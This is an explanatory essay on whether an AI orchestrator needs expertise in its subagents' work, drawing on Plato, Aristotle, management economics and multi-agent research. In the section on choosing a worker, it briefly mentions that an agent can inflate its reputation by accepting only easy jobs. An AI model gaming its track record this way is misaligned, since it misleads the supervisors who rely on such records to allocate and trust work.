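# Whether a supervising AI agent needs expertise in the work of its subagents

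## What a supervising agent does and what it might need to know

A supervising agent is an AI system that sets subtasks for other AI systems and decides what to do with their results. Most such systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by adding software that converts its text into actions, such as searching the web, running code or opening files. The agent then reads the results and chooses its next step.

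*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator splits a job into parts, hands them to specialised agents and combines the results. These specialised agents are called subagents, or workers, and each usually has its own tools and its own context (the text available to the model as it works). "Supervisor" is a broader term for any agent that sets subtasks for others and decides what to do with the results; an orchestrator is a supervisor built as an AI model. Workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad division of the job or a bad choice of worker spoils all the work that depends on it.

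Suppose a company that makes bicycle trailers asks an AI assistant whether to start selling in Portugal. A useful market report needs web research on demand and rival products, a calculation of when sales would cover the cost of entry, and a check of the rules on product safety and refunds. The assistant can act as an orchestrator, giving the research to one subagent, the calculation to a second that writes and runs code, and the legal check to a third with access to a legal database. Does the orchestrator need to know any law to write the report from their results?

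Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that works roughly this way. A lead agent plans the research, creates subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to send out more. On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. This is weak evidence about what a supervisor must know, because Opus was the stronger of the two models and Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to the extra text that many agents can process.

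In everyday use, "expertise" covers three things that a supervisor might have. Execution skill is the ability to do the subtask oneself, here to find the safety rules and apply them to a trailer. Judging skill is the ability to tell a good legal memo from a bad one. Allocation knowledge is knowing which worker is good at what. A supervisor can have it without being able to do any of the work, much as a clinic's receptionist knows which doctor should see a rash. People often have all three together, but the three are less closely linked in language models. Reid and colleagues note that a model may solve expert coding problems and then fail at a basic web page, so its success at one task is a poor guide to its ability at the next.

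### Eight decisions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation", together with a transfer of authority and responsibility. For the trailer report, that sequence can be divided into eight decisions: choosing the goal, dividing the task, choosing the worker, choosing when to delegate, writing the brief, accepting or rejecting the result, combining the results, and stopping.

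The end is the purpose behind the request. The company asked about Portugal, but it may want to know whether to expand abroad at all, or it may need figures to show a bank. To work out which, the supervising agent needs to know about the client more than about law or arithmetic. Some familiarity with the work still helps, for example in noticing that nobody publishes sales figures for bicycle trailers, so the report will need another measure of demand.

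To divide the task, the orchestrator has to recognize that it includes a legal question. It need not be able to answer the question, so this takes much less than execution skill, but an orchestrator that knew nothing about product safety law would leave out the legal check, and no subagent would notice the gap. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until each part has an outcome that someone can check precisely. To follow this rule, an orchestrator must foresee what checking each part would involve, which already takes some judging skill. They also point to feudal reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system, the Manager, sets goals for another part, the Worker. The Manager learns which goals lead to reward without mastering the Worker's elementary actions. But it learns this from rewards over many trials, and an orchestrator that gets one request for one report has no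 such practice.

An orchestrator uses allocation knowledge to choose a worker. It can draw this knowledge from agent registers, records of finished work or its own past dealings with agents. Records can mislead because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy jobs. The orchestrator could also do the work itself, and for a short, routine subtask the overhead of delegating can exceed the value of the work. It therefore needs a fair estimate of its own abilities as well as those of others.

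The orchestrator has to decide when to start each part, because some parts depend on others. The calculation needs prices from the research, while the legal check can start at once. The orchestrator therefore has to know what each part needs and what it produces, and it helps to know which workers are slow. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked, so one slow search could delay the whole job.

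A brief is a supervisor's instruction to a subagent, covering the aim, context, limits and form of the result. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write short briefs, such as a request to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Better briefs fixed much of this, and writing them required a clear division of the work but no knowledge of semiconductors. The brief on the legal rules for the trailer is harder to write. Which rules apply may depend on whether the trailer carries luggage or children, and an orchestrator without legal knowledge may not think to mention this. Execution skill seems most useful here, unless the subagent knows enough to ask. But it can also do harm, because, as Tomašev and colleagues describe, an experienced person may overestimate what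 a less experienced one knows and leave the request underspecified.

When the memo arrives, the supervisor can accept it, send it back, give the job to another worker, or escalate the decision, which means passing it to a more capable agent or a person. This choice is the most obvious use of the skill of judging work. Anthropic's early agents lacked that skill. They regularly chose web pages written to rank high in search results over academic papers and personal blogs, and human testers had to catch the problem.

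Combining the results takes a different kind of judgement, because every part may be correct and the whole still wrong. If the research quotes prices with sales tax and the calculation assumes prices without it, neither subagent can see a mistake in its own work. Reid and colleagues give a more serious hypothetical example. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean repaired and invites residents to use power normally, and the resulting surge causes a second blackout. To catch this kind of error, a supervisor needs to know enough of both vocabularies to notice that they conflict.

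A supervising agent decides when to stop by judging whether the report is good enough and whether another round would improve it. Anthropic's early agents were bad at this. They created 50 subagents for simple queries and kept searching for sources that did not exist. The engineers responded by writing rules of thumb into the lead agent's instructions: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. These rules came from people who had watched the agent fail, so it did not have to work out for itself how much effort a question deserved.

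### Work that is cheap to check

How much skill a supervisor needs in judging work depends heavily on the task. A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check easily and reliably, for example by running tests. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five marks of such a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the outcome of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Wei has the training of AI models in mind. For a supervisor reviewing a single legal memo, running many checks at once matters little, but agreement, speed and accuracy matter a great deal.

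In Wei's examples, a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The parts of the trailer report vary in the same way. The orchestrator can rerun the calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes as it should, and it can look up each rule that the legal memo cites. But it can find a rule that the memo missed only by repeating the legal search.

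Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar split when they had language models check answers to nine sets of problems. Checking brought larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in questions that depend on stored knowledge. For those questions, they argue, confirming an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics paper, and with a good set of test cases, anyone can check a program without reading it. Someone with the relevant skill has to write the key or the tests, but it need not be the supervisor. The remaining tasks are not all hard to check for the same reason. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on LessWrong, compares the usual division into easy and hard to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and a commenter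 on the post separates out the tasks that are merely expensive to check. This distinction matters to a supervisor because more spending can cover an expensive check but can't settle a disagreement over what a good result would be.

### How much checking adds

A little arithmetic shows what judging skill is worth. Let a worker be right with probability p. The supervisor accepts right results at rate a and wrong results at rate b. The share of accepted results that are right is then

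pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a worker that is right 70% of the time makes 100 attempts, getting 70 right and 30 wrong. A supervisor that accepts 90% of right results and 90% of wrong ones (a = b = 0.9) will accept 63 right results and 27 wrong ones. Of those 90 results, 70% are right, so checking has not improved on the worker's own accuracy. If b falls to 0.2 while a stays at 0.9, the supervisor accepts 63 right results and only 6 wrong ones, and the share that are right rises to about 91%.

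The ratio of a to b matters, and strictness alone does not improve quality. If a supervisor rejects nine results in ten at random, the share of accepted results that are correct is the same as if it had accepted everything, but it needs ten times as many attempts. Lu and colleagues call this share "precision", and the amount by which it exceeds the worker's own accuracy the "verifier gain". They tested it by having models retry problems until a checking model accepted an answer. With up to ten attempts allowed, the predicted gains closely followed the real ones.

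Small differences in the accuracy of accepted results have a larger effect when a job has many parts. If a report depends on ten independent subtasks and each accepted result has a 70% chance of being right, all ten are right about 3% of the time. If each has a 91% chance, all ten are right about 40% of the time.

Measured acceptance rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work on 222 tasks. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that accepted 67.4% of right solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. The table shows the formula's results for these rates, assuming throughout that the worker is right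 70% of the time.

| Checker | a | b | Share of accepted results that are right | Chance that ten are all right | Attempts per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3% | 1.1 |
| Moderately skilled | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Language model on mathematics (*Checking the Checkers*) | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra's checking programs (Yin and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 71% | 2.0 |

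The last row makes the programs look better than they are, and running a program also differs from having a supervisor read a memo. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, most wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. On one banking task, a program written by GPT-6 Astra rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up. A supervisor with such a checker would get a result quickly on some tasks and never on others, rather than after two attempts on average.

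The formula also rests on assumptions that don't fully hold in real work. It assumes that someone redoes rejected work and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but a subagent that overlooked a rule once may well overlook it again. The figures for ten subtasks also assume that errors are independent, but Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs. Correlated errors make a flawless report more likely. If ten unchecked subtasks all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 70%, not 3%. But correlated errors also weaken the check, because a supervisor built on the same model as its subagents may miss the errors they make. Lu and colleagues found that the more a checking model's own answers resembled those of the model it checked, the more wrong answers it accepted.

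Even so, the variables show how each kind of knowledge could help. Judging skill widens the gap between a and b, and allocation knowledge raises p. A supervisor that finds a worker with 91% accuracy does as well without any checking as the moderately skilled checker does with a worker at 70%, but somebody must have judged that worker's earlier results to know its accuracy. Execution skill has no variable of its own and helps only insofar as it leads to better briefs or better judgement.

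Where a supervisor lacks the expertise to inspect a result, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party, such as an auditing agent, a human expert or a panel. The company's orchestrator could send the legal memo to a second legal agent or to a lawyer. It would then have to know which auditor to trust, and what to do if the auditor and the first subagent disagreed. This leaves open which of the three kinds of knowledge a supervisor must have itself, and whether it can rely on others for the kinds it lacks.

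## Plato's ruler and the evidence from human managers

Two of Plato's dialogues, written in the fourth century BC, lead to different answers about whether someone can direct work they cannot do. In the *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), an unnamed visitor called the Stranger tries to define the art of ruling. He first divides knowledge into skills like carpentry, which exist only in the making of things, and subjects like arithmetic, which yield only knowledge. He groups ruling with arithmetic because a king does little with his hands.

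The Stranger then divides the intellectual arts into those that only judge and those that also command. Someone who does a calculation has finished once he has judged the numbers. An architect, or master builder, is "a ruler of workmen, not a workman himself", but he has to stay and give each workman orders until the job is done. His art is one of command, and so is the king's. A further division removes heralds, who pass on other people's orders as a shopkeeper resells other people's goods.

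Plato's architect contributes his knowledge of building and leaves the labour to the workmen. Just before this passage, Plato has the Stranger argue that a private citizen who can advise a public physician possesses the physician's art, whatever post he holds. The architect is therefore a good model for a supervisor who understands the work but leaves others to do it, not for one who doesn't understand it.

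Later in the dialogue the Stranger compares separating ruling from the other arts to refining gold, where earth and stones wash out easily but silver and copper have to be removed with fire. The arts hardest to separate from ruling are rhetoric, generalship and judging. An orator knows how to persuade a crowd, but deciding whether to use persuasion or force, or to do nothing, belongs to another art. A general knows how to wage war, but deciding between war and peace also belongs to another art. A judge applies laws received from the lawgiver. In each case the art of deciding whether to act controls the art of acting, and the Stranger concludes that the kingly art "ought not to act itself". It decides the right or wrong time to begin the most important measures, and the other arts carry them out. Another translation has "a fitting opportunity" where Fowler has "time", which makes it clearer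 that the ruler has to recognise an occasion as well as choose a date.

### The doctor and the quack

Plato's *Charmides* contains an argument that casts doubt on this arrangement. In it, Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what is knowledge and what isn't. He and Socrates had expected people with this knowledge never to attempt what they did not understand and to hand each task to someone who did, which sounds like what a supervisor should ideally be trained to do.

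Socrates objects that each branch of knowledge has its own subject, and that the subject of medicine is health and disease. To test whether a man is a doctor, one must check whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right, which only someone with medical knowledge can do. A tester who knows only about knowledge can tell, at most, that the man knows something, but not that it is medicine. The tester therefore can't distinguish a doctor from a quack, and the plan of handing each task to the right person fails. Knowledge about knowledge might still have a more modest use, in helping people to learn and to question others about subjects they have studied themselves.

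Aristotle, in *Politics*, meets the same difficulty when he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. He first gives the argument against it, that physicians should answer to physicians and that people who know geometry should choose geometers. He replies that every art also has people who understand its principles without practising it, and that we trust their judgement no less. He adds that a crowd may judge as well as the experts even if each member knows less, and that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. A householder judges a house better than its builder does, and a steersman judges a rudder better than the man who made it.

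Socrates and Aristotle disagree less than they seem to about whether someone who has studied medicine without practising it can judge doctors. By the test in *Statesman*, anyone able to advise a doctor already has the doctor's art, so Socrates could let such a person examine doctors. They do disagree about the householder, who may know nothing about building. If Socrates is right, the householder can't tell a good builder from a bad one, but Aristotle thinks the householder judges the house better than its builder does.

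Socrates and Aristotle can both be right, because they are talking about different judgements. Socrates asks whether a practitioner knows his business, which a householder would like to know before hiring anyone. Aristotle is talking about judging a finished product in daily use. The householder will find out in the first wet winter if the roof leaks, but may not learn that a beam is too thin until it breaks. Similarly, the bicycle-trailer company can tell whether its market report is clear and answers its question, but it might not discover that the legal memo omits a safety rule until a regulator stops a shipment. Aristotle's reply works only for faults that show up in use early enough for someone to fix them.

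Aristotle also disagrees with the Stranger about whether ruling is a single art. The Stranger holds that statesman, king, householder and master all share one science. Aristotle calls this a mistake at the start of his book, because he thinks the roles differ in kind. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to build a general-purpose supervisor. If directing is a single art, an agent that has learned it on software projects should be able to run a legal review, but if there are several such arts, its success in software would tell us little about how it would do in law. Aristotle also ties a master's knowledge closely to the work, saying that the master must know how to order what the slave must know how to do. Masters who could afford a steward left even the ordering to him and took up politics or philosophy.

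### Can anyone decide when to act without knowing how?

The Stranger's own example of war and peace is a good test of his claim. Suppose that the ruler counts peace as zero, victory as a gain of G and defeat as a loss of L, and that the chance of victory is p. War is worth starting only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently if

p > L / (G + L)

If defeat would be three times as bad as victory would be good, going to war is worthwhile only if the chance of victory exceeds 75%. That threshold depends on what the city values, and a general has no special authority over that. But to estimate the chance of victory, the ruler must rely on someone who understands troops, supplies and terrain.

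Suppose the general estimates an 80% chance of winning and the ruler goes to war. If the true chance was 60%, the expected result is a loss of 0.6 times the value of victory, even though the ruler made no mistake in his reasoning. The same problem arises with timing. An army might have a 60% chance of winning if it marches now, because snow will close the mountain passes, and an 80% chance if it waits for spring. The ruler doesn't need to know how to take a pass, but he needs to know that the season matters or have a general who brings it up without being asked.

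The ruler can do without military information only when the answer would be the same for every plausible value of p, the probability of victory, for example when nothing that victory could bring is worth a war. In all other cases he still needs no skill in fighting, as the Stranger says, but the quality of his decision depends on the accuracy of the estimate. He then faces the problem in *Charmides* of telling a general who knows from one who only sounds as if he does.

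### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman traced his version of this problem back to *Charmides*. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to use, so he can't start by comparing their claims with his own, as a scientist assessing a colleague can. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions.

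Goldman disagrees with the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. He thinks a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think those reasons are good, and he lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use to judge this.

Arguments come first in his list. Much of what an expert asserts is "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. The novice will also struggle to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the novice has some evidence of who knows more. This evidence is weak, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. The weakness matters more with language models, which produce fluent replies whether or not they are right.

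A novice can also count how many other experts take each side. Suppose that every expert is right 70% of the time and that three say yes while one says no. If they reached their views independently, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that yes is correct is about 84%. If two of the three are just repeating the third, each side has only one independent opinion and the chance is 50%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and several copies of one language model could easily resemble those followers.

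In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument about opinions that are not independent. The principle might fail, for example, when a follower has chosen his guru carefully. His agreement adds nothing to the guru's arguments, but his choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. A supervisor would have to know how agreement came about before giving it any weight.

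Credentials and ratings are appraisals by what Goldman calls "meta-experts", people who know who is good in a field. They save the novice much work, but he has to trust whoever issued them. Goldman points out that certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs the certifiers consider fundamental. Credentials therefore rest on agreement among experts, and if a whole field is wrong, its certifiers will pass people who share its errors. A later article, also called *Experts*, treats meta-expertise as expertise in one more specific domain. This description fits allocation knowledge well, since a supervisor must have learned it somewhere.

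Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to see. A novice can find out who paid for a study without understanding its statistics. Knowing that one expert is biased is a reason to discount that expert's view, but it doesn't show that the other expert is competent. It also helps little when both experts, or everyone in the field, have something to gain.

The last kind of evidence is the expert's track record, which offers the best answer to Socrates' argument. Some claims that a novice can't assess today become easy to check later. For example, anyone can see whether a river flooded on the day a hydrologist predicted. But useful records take time to build. An expert who is right 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten claims right about 15% of the time, and will then look like one who is right 90% of the time. Records are also thinnest for the claims that matter most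 here, such as a statement that no other safety rule applies, which may never be clearly tested.

Not everyone thinks this list can be made good enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critical reply, agrees with Goldman that novices should not try to settle the disputed question themselves, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. But as its title indicates, it proposes abandoning the problem rather than looking for a better solution. A supervisor with two conflicting legal memos can't abandon the problem so easily, although it can escalate the decision or wait for more evidence.

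### The boss who approves everything

Economists have studied what happens when the person in charge knows less than the person doing the work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but senior managers may hold sway over the directors, and those managers often approve whatever the divisions propose.

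For example, a boss can choose one of three projects or none at all. One is worth 100 to her, one is worth nothing and one would lose her 200, but she can't tell which is which. If she picked at random, she would lose 33 on average. Her subordinate has studied all three and recommends his favourite. His favourite is never the project that loses money, and there is a 60% chance that it is the one worth 100 to her. His recommendation is therefore worth 60 to her on average, so she approves it. She would have approved whichever project he named, so he has the real authority over the choice even though she has the formal authority.

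In the general model the boss learns the value of every project with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Her best project is worth B, and his favourite is worth a fraction α of that to her on average. Her expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her own investigation

Let B be 100, α be 0.6 and e be 0.8, and suppose the boss is so busy that E is only 0.1. Out of 100 such decisions, she makes 10 on her own knowledge and approves 72 proposals she can't assess. In the other 18, neither she nor her subordinate knows enough, and nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, she gains an average of 53.2 per decision. If she were informed half the time and nothing else changed, she would gain an average of 74.

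In the model, however, a subordinate whose boss often overrules him has less reason to investigate. If his effort falls in proportion to the share of decisions she leaves open to him, e drops from 0.8 to about 0.44 and her gain is only about 63, so better knowledge is worth about half as much as it first seemed. Aghion and Tirole therefore see an advantage in handing some decisions over entirely, and they predict that bosses will keep the decisions they know well from experience.

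The 72 approvals matter most for a supervising agent, because approvals like these add nothing to the worker's own accuracy, however much formal authority the supervisor has. Overload has the same effect as ignorance. A boss who oversees too many activities has no time to learn about each, and an orchestrator is in a similar position if it receives long reports from 20 subagents at once and has room to read only their summaries.

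The result depends on Aghion and Tirole's explicit assumption that the boss would always rather have the subordinate's favourite project than no project. Suppose instead that in the 40% of cases where his favourite isn't hers, it is the one that loses 200. Following his recommendation then loses 20 on average, and a boss who knows nothing else should refuse everything. If he can supply evidence that she can verify, she can do better by approving a proposal only when he has shown that it is not the harmful one. She still can't rank the projects, but being able to check one kind of proof makes her formal authority useful. An orchestrator that knows no law could similarly insist that a legal memo quote the text of every rule it relies on, which would expose invented rules but not missing ones.

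The comparison with AI agents has limits. In the model, a subordinate who has investigated is never mistaken, and he makes bad proposals only because his aims differ from the boss's. A subagent can have the right aim and still get the law wrong. The loss of initiative also has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent that starts each task with no memory of being overruled. And in the model, the boss is ignorant because his time is limited, whereas Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies assumes that the people at the top can solve problems that the workers cannot.

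### Do managers who know the work get better results?

If ignorant bosses approve bad proposals, organisations whose leaders know the work should do better. Amanda Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked for this pattern in American hospitals. She checked whether the chief executives of the top 100 hospitals in each of cancer, digestive disorders, and heart treatment and surgery, as ranked by *U.S. News & World Report* in 2009, had trained as doctors. Quality scores were about 25% higher in the hospitals run by doctors.

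Goodall reported an association and did not claim that doctors make better chief executives. Her data came from a single point in time, so they are equally consistent with famous hospitals finding it easier to attract eminent doctors to run them. The sample contained only highly ranked hospitals, so it provides little evidence about ordinary ones. The ranking also drew partly on a survey in which specialists named the best hospitals, and they may favor those run by a respected colleague.

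Even if physician-leaders do improve hospital care, that would not show whether their skill at treating patients is the reason. A chief executive who trained as a heart surgeon cannot treat leukaemia, yet the study counts her as a physician-leader when it scores her hospital's cancer care. If her training helps there, it must help in some way other than through surgical skill, perhaps because she can recognise good medical evidence or knows which doctors to believe. That would make her more like Aristotle's educated non-practitioner than Socrates' doctor.

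Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, came nearer to measuring execution skill, using surveys of about 35,000 workers in the United States and Britain. Their measures included whether the boss could do the worker's job if necessary, whether the boss had risen through the firm, and how competent the worker thought the boss was. The boss's competence predicted job satisfaction more strongly than anything else they examined. Some of the data followed the same people over time, and workers who stayed in the same job became more satisfied when their rating of their supervisor's competence rose.

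Because the study followed the same people over time, its result can't be explained by some workers being cheerful all their lives and rating everything highly. But a good year at the firm might still raise both a worker's mood and her opinion of the boss, and the same worker reported both. Artz, Goodall and Oswald also tried a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect, and described its results as tentative. More important for supervising agents, the study measured how workers felt, not how good their work was. People may like a boss who understands their job because she sets reasonable deadlines or gives fair credit, and a subagent gains nothing from either.

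A later paper, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019), studied English public hospitals and found little evidence that changing the chief executive changed a hospital's performance. If it makes little difference who the chief executive is, it can't make much difference whether he or she trained as a doctor. English public hospitals may give their leaders less freedom than American hospitals do, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other, but the English one makes it harder to attribute Goodall's 25% to medical knowledge.

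*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) measures more directly how well managers could do their subordinates' work. It uses records from 131 firms of sales managers' own earlier sales and their teams' later sales. Firms tended to promote their best salespeople, but among those promoted, the people who had sold more before promotion were worse managers, as measured by their subordinates' sales.

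The likelier explanation is that firms demanded less managerial promise from star sellers, not that skill at selling harms a manager. An average seller would then have had to show unusual talent for management to win the same promotion. The pattern could not arise if being good at sales were enough to make someone good at managing salespeople. But everyone in the sample had sold for a living, so the study can compare managers with more and less sales skill, but not managers with and without sales experience.

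## Orchestrators that decide but do not act

Benson, Li and Shue's sales records could not show how someone who had never sold would run a sales team. Engineers can come closer to testing this with AI agents, because they decide which tools an agent has. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that has no tools for doing the work itself. Like the king in the *Statesman*, it gives orders that others carry out. But a language model that can't run a search may still have extensive knowledge of the subject, so taking away a supervisor's tools doesn't by itself show how little knowledge it needs.

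### Delegate and Finish

AOrchestra's orchestrator has ten turns in total and can take only two actions. Delegate creates a subagent and gives it a subtask, and Finish ends the job with an answer. When it delegates, the orchestrator provides an instruction, which states the aim and the criteria for success; the context, or the earlier findings it considers necessary for the subagent; a set of tools; and the language model that will run the subagent. The subagent works for up to 50 steps. Another language model then summarises the record of its work, so the orchestrator judges most work from summaries.

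One of the examples comes from GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants that have short answers but require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The question is how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's 2015 exhibition named after that year's zodiac animal have a visible hand. The orchestrator, running Google's Gemini-3-Flash, identified 2015 as the year of the ram and told a subagent to find the exhibition, find the set of figures and count the hands. It also suggested, from memory, that the figures were Tang dynasty ceramics with catalogue numbers from 1975.1.784 to 1975.1.795.

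The subagent reported that those numbers belonged to unrelated works. In its second brief the orchestrator ruled them out and proposed the correct range, and by the third it knew that the figures were Qing dynasty jade. The counting took longer. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands are inside its sleeves, and the orchestrator copied this into the next brief. By its seventh turn, the orchestrator also had a description in which each of the other eleven figures holds an object. It sent three more subagents to check for other hidden hands and finished on its tenth turn with the correct answer, 11, at a total cost of $3.06.

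The orchestrator never saw a picture of the figures. It reasoned that a figure holding something must show a hand. It mostly added memory, because each subagent started afresh and only the orchestrator could pass findings from one to the next or stop a later subagent from repeating an earlier mistake.

Ruan and colleagues used 50 GAIA questions to test how much it matters which findings an orchestrator passes to its subagents. The subagents solved 43 when given only an instruction, 42 when given everything the orchestrator had seen, and 48 when given context the orchestrator had selected. Differences of five or six questions could partly be luck. If they are real, a supervisor helps both by providing context and by leaving some out, so it has to judge what is relevant to a subtask it can't perform.

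### A weaker orchestrator with the same subagent

Ruan and colleagues then used Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, as the orchestrator and kept Gemini-3-Flash as the subagent. They tested both the original Qwen3-8B and a fine-tuned version on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. The table compares the results with those of Gemini-3-Flash working without an orchestrator, once in a simple loop of reasoning and acting (ReAct) and once in OpenHands, a more elaborate single-agent framework.

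| Orchestrator | Questions solved (of 165) | Accuracy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple loop) | 81 | 49.09% | $0.07 |
| None (OpenHands) | 109 | 66.06% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 94 | 56.97% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 113 | 68.48% | $0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 132 | 80.00% | $0.79 |

The OpenHands result casts doubt on Ruan and colleagues' conclusion that orchestration is useful even with an 8B model in charge. They base it on the weak orchestrator beating the simple loop, but the same subagent model solved 15 more questions alone in OpenHands, a better framework, than it did under Qwen3-8B. On these figures, a poor orchestrator can be worse than none. Even the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B beat OpenHands by only four questions, a difference that chance could easily produce.

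The experiment may overstate the weak orchestrator's ability. Most subagents see only their own part of a job, but on GAIA the subagent's prompt also included the original question "for reference". A capable subagent could therefore make up for bad instructions by reading what the user wanted.

To produce the fine-tuning data, Gemini-3-Flash orchestrated tasks from another collection, TaskCraft, which yielded about 2,000 records of its decisions. Qwen3-8B then learned to reproduce those decisions, including when to delegate, what to write in the brief, which tools to grant and when to finish. This recovered 19 of the 38 correct answers lost by changing the orchestrator. Because the records came from other tasks, they probably taught Qwen3-8B few of the facts needed for GAIA. It seems to have learned habits of orchestration instead, including persistence. The fine-tuned model made 56% more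 attempts than before, which helps explain why its cost nearly doubled.

That makes it plausible that half the loss came from poor orchestrating habits, which a small model can correct without learning to do the work. The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the other half. It could be that Qwen3-8B is worse than Gemini-3-Flash at almost everything, including following instructions, reading summaries and knowing about the world, or that copying 2,000 records is too simple a form of training. The Conductor, a small model that learns by trial and error to direct much larger ones, is a more ambitious attempt at the same thing.

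The orchestrator's ability to do the tasks did not enable it to judge which model was worth the money. When the Gemini-3-Flash orchestrator could choose among several models for its subagents, accuracy was 72.12%, against 80.00% when every subagent ran on Gemini-3-Flash. This saved nine cents a question, but 13 fewer questions were answered correctly. Ruan and colleagues then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, study records of the orchestrator's choices and rewrite its instructions over five rounds. Accuracy rose to 75.15% and the cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The gain of five questions may be noise, but the saving is large.

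### Lead agents that can also do the work

Most commercial systems are less strict. Anthropic's research system has a separate subagent for citations as well as those that search, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Anthropic dealt with vague briefs mainly by dividing the work more clearly, which suits research because one question splits easily into several. In its own account of the system, Anthropic warned that such systems are poorly suited to jobs where all the agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another. It said this applied to most coding tasks, and that language models were not yet good at delegating to other agents in real time. The method is also expensive, using about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, according to ZenML, a company that makes software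 for running AI systems.

Coding products delegate anyway. The software developer Willison (2025) was sceptical of multi-agent systems until Anthropic's account persuaded him, but he had already taken apart Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it handed some research on code to a subagent. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor now share. A main agent has ordinary tools and can do the whole job itself, but it can also call subagents. The products differ mainly in their subagents. Claude Code offers general-purpose ones, while Cursor recommends specialists. All three also support a mode in which a planning agent divides up the task before work starts.

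A main agent like this must decide whether to delegate at all, a decision AOrchestra's orchestrator never has to make. To test this decision, Ding and colleagues used 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation on them. Annotators marked 89 as worth delegating and 77 as easy enough for one agent. The tests ran on Kimi-Code, an open-source framework, so the results describe the models in a common setting, not the commercial products.

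Some models delegated too often and others too rarely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need it, while MiniMax-M3 failed to delegate on 79.7% of those that did. Delegation also depended on which subagents were available. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could call only a general explorer, coder and planner, it failed to delegate on 52.8% of the tasks worth delegating. On the same tasks, with specialists such as a financial-market analyst available, that rate fell to 16.8%, but its rate of needless delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. The model was apparently responding more to the available subagents than to what each task required.

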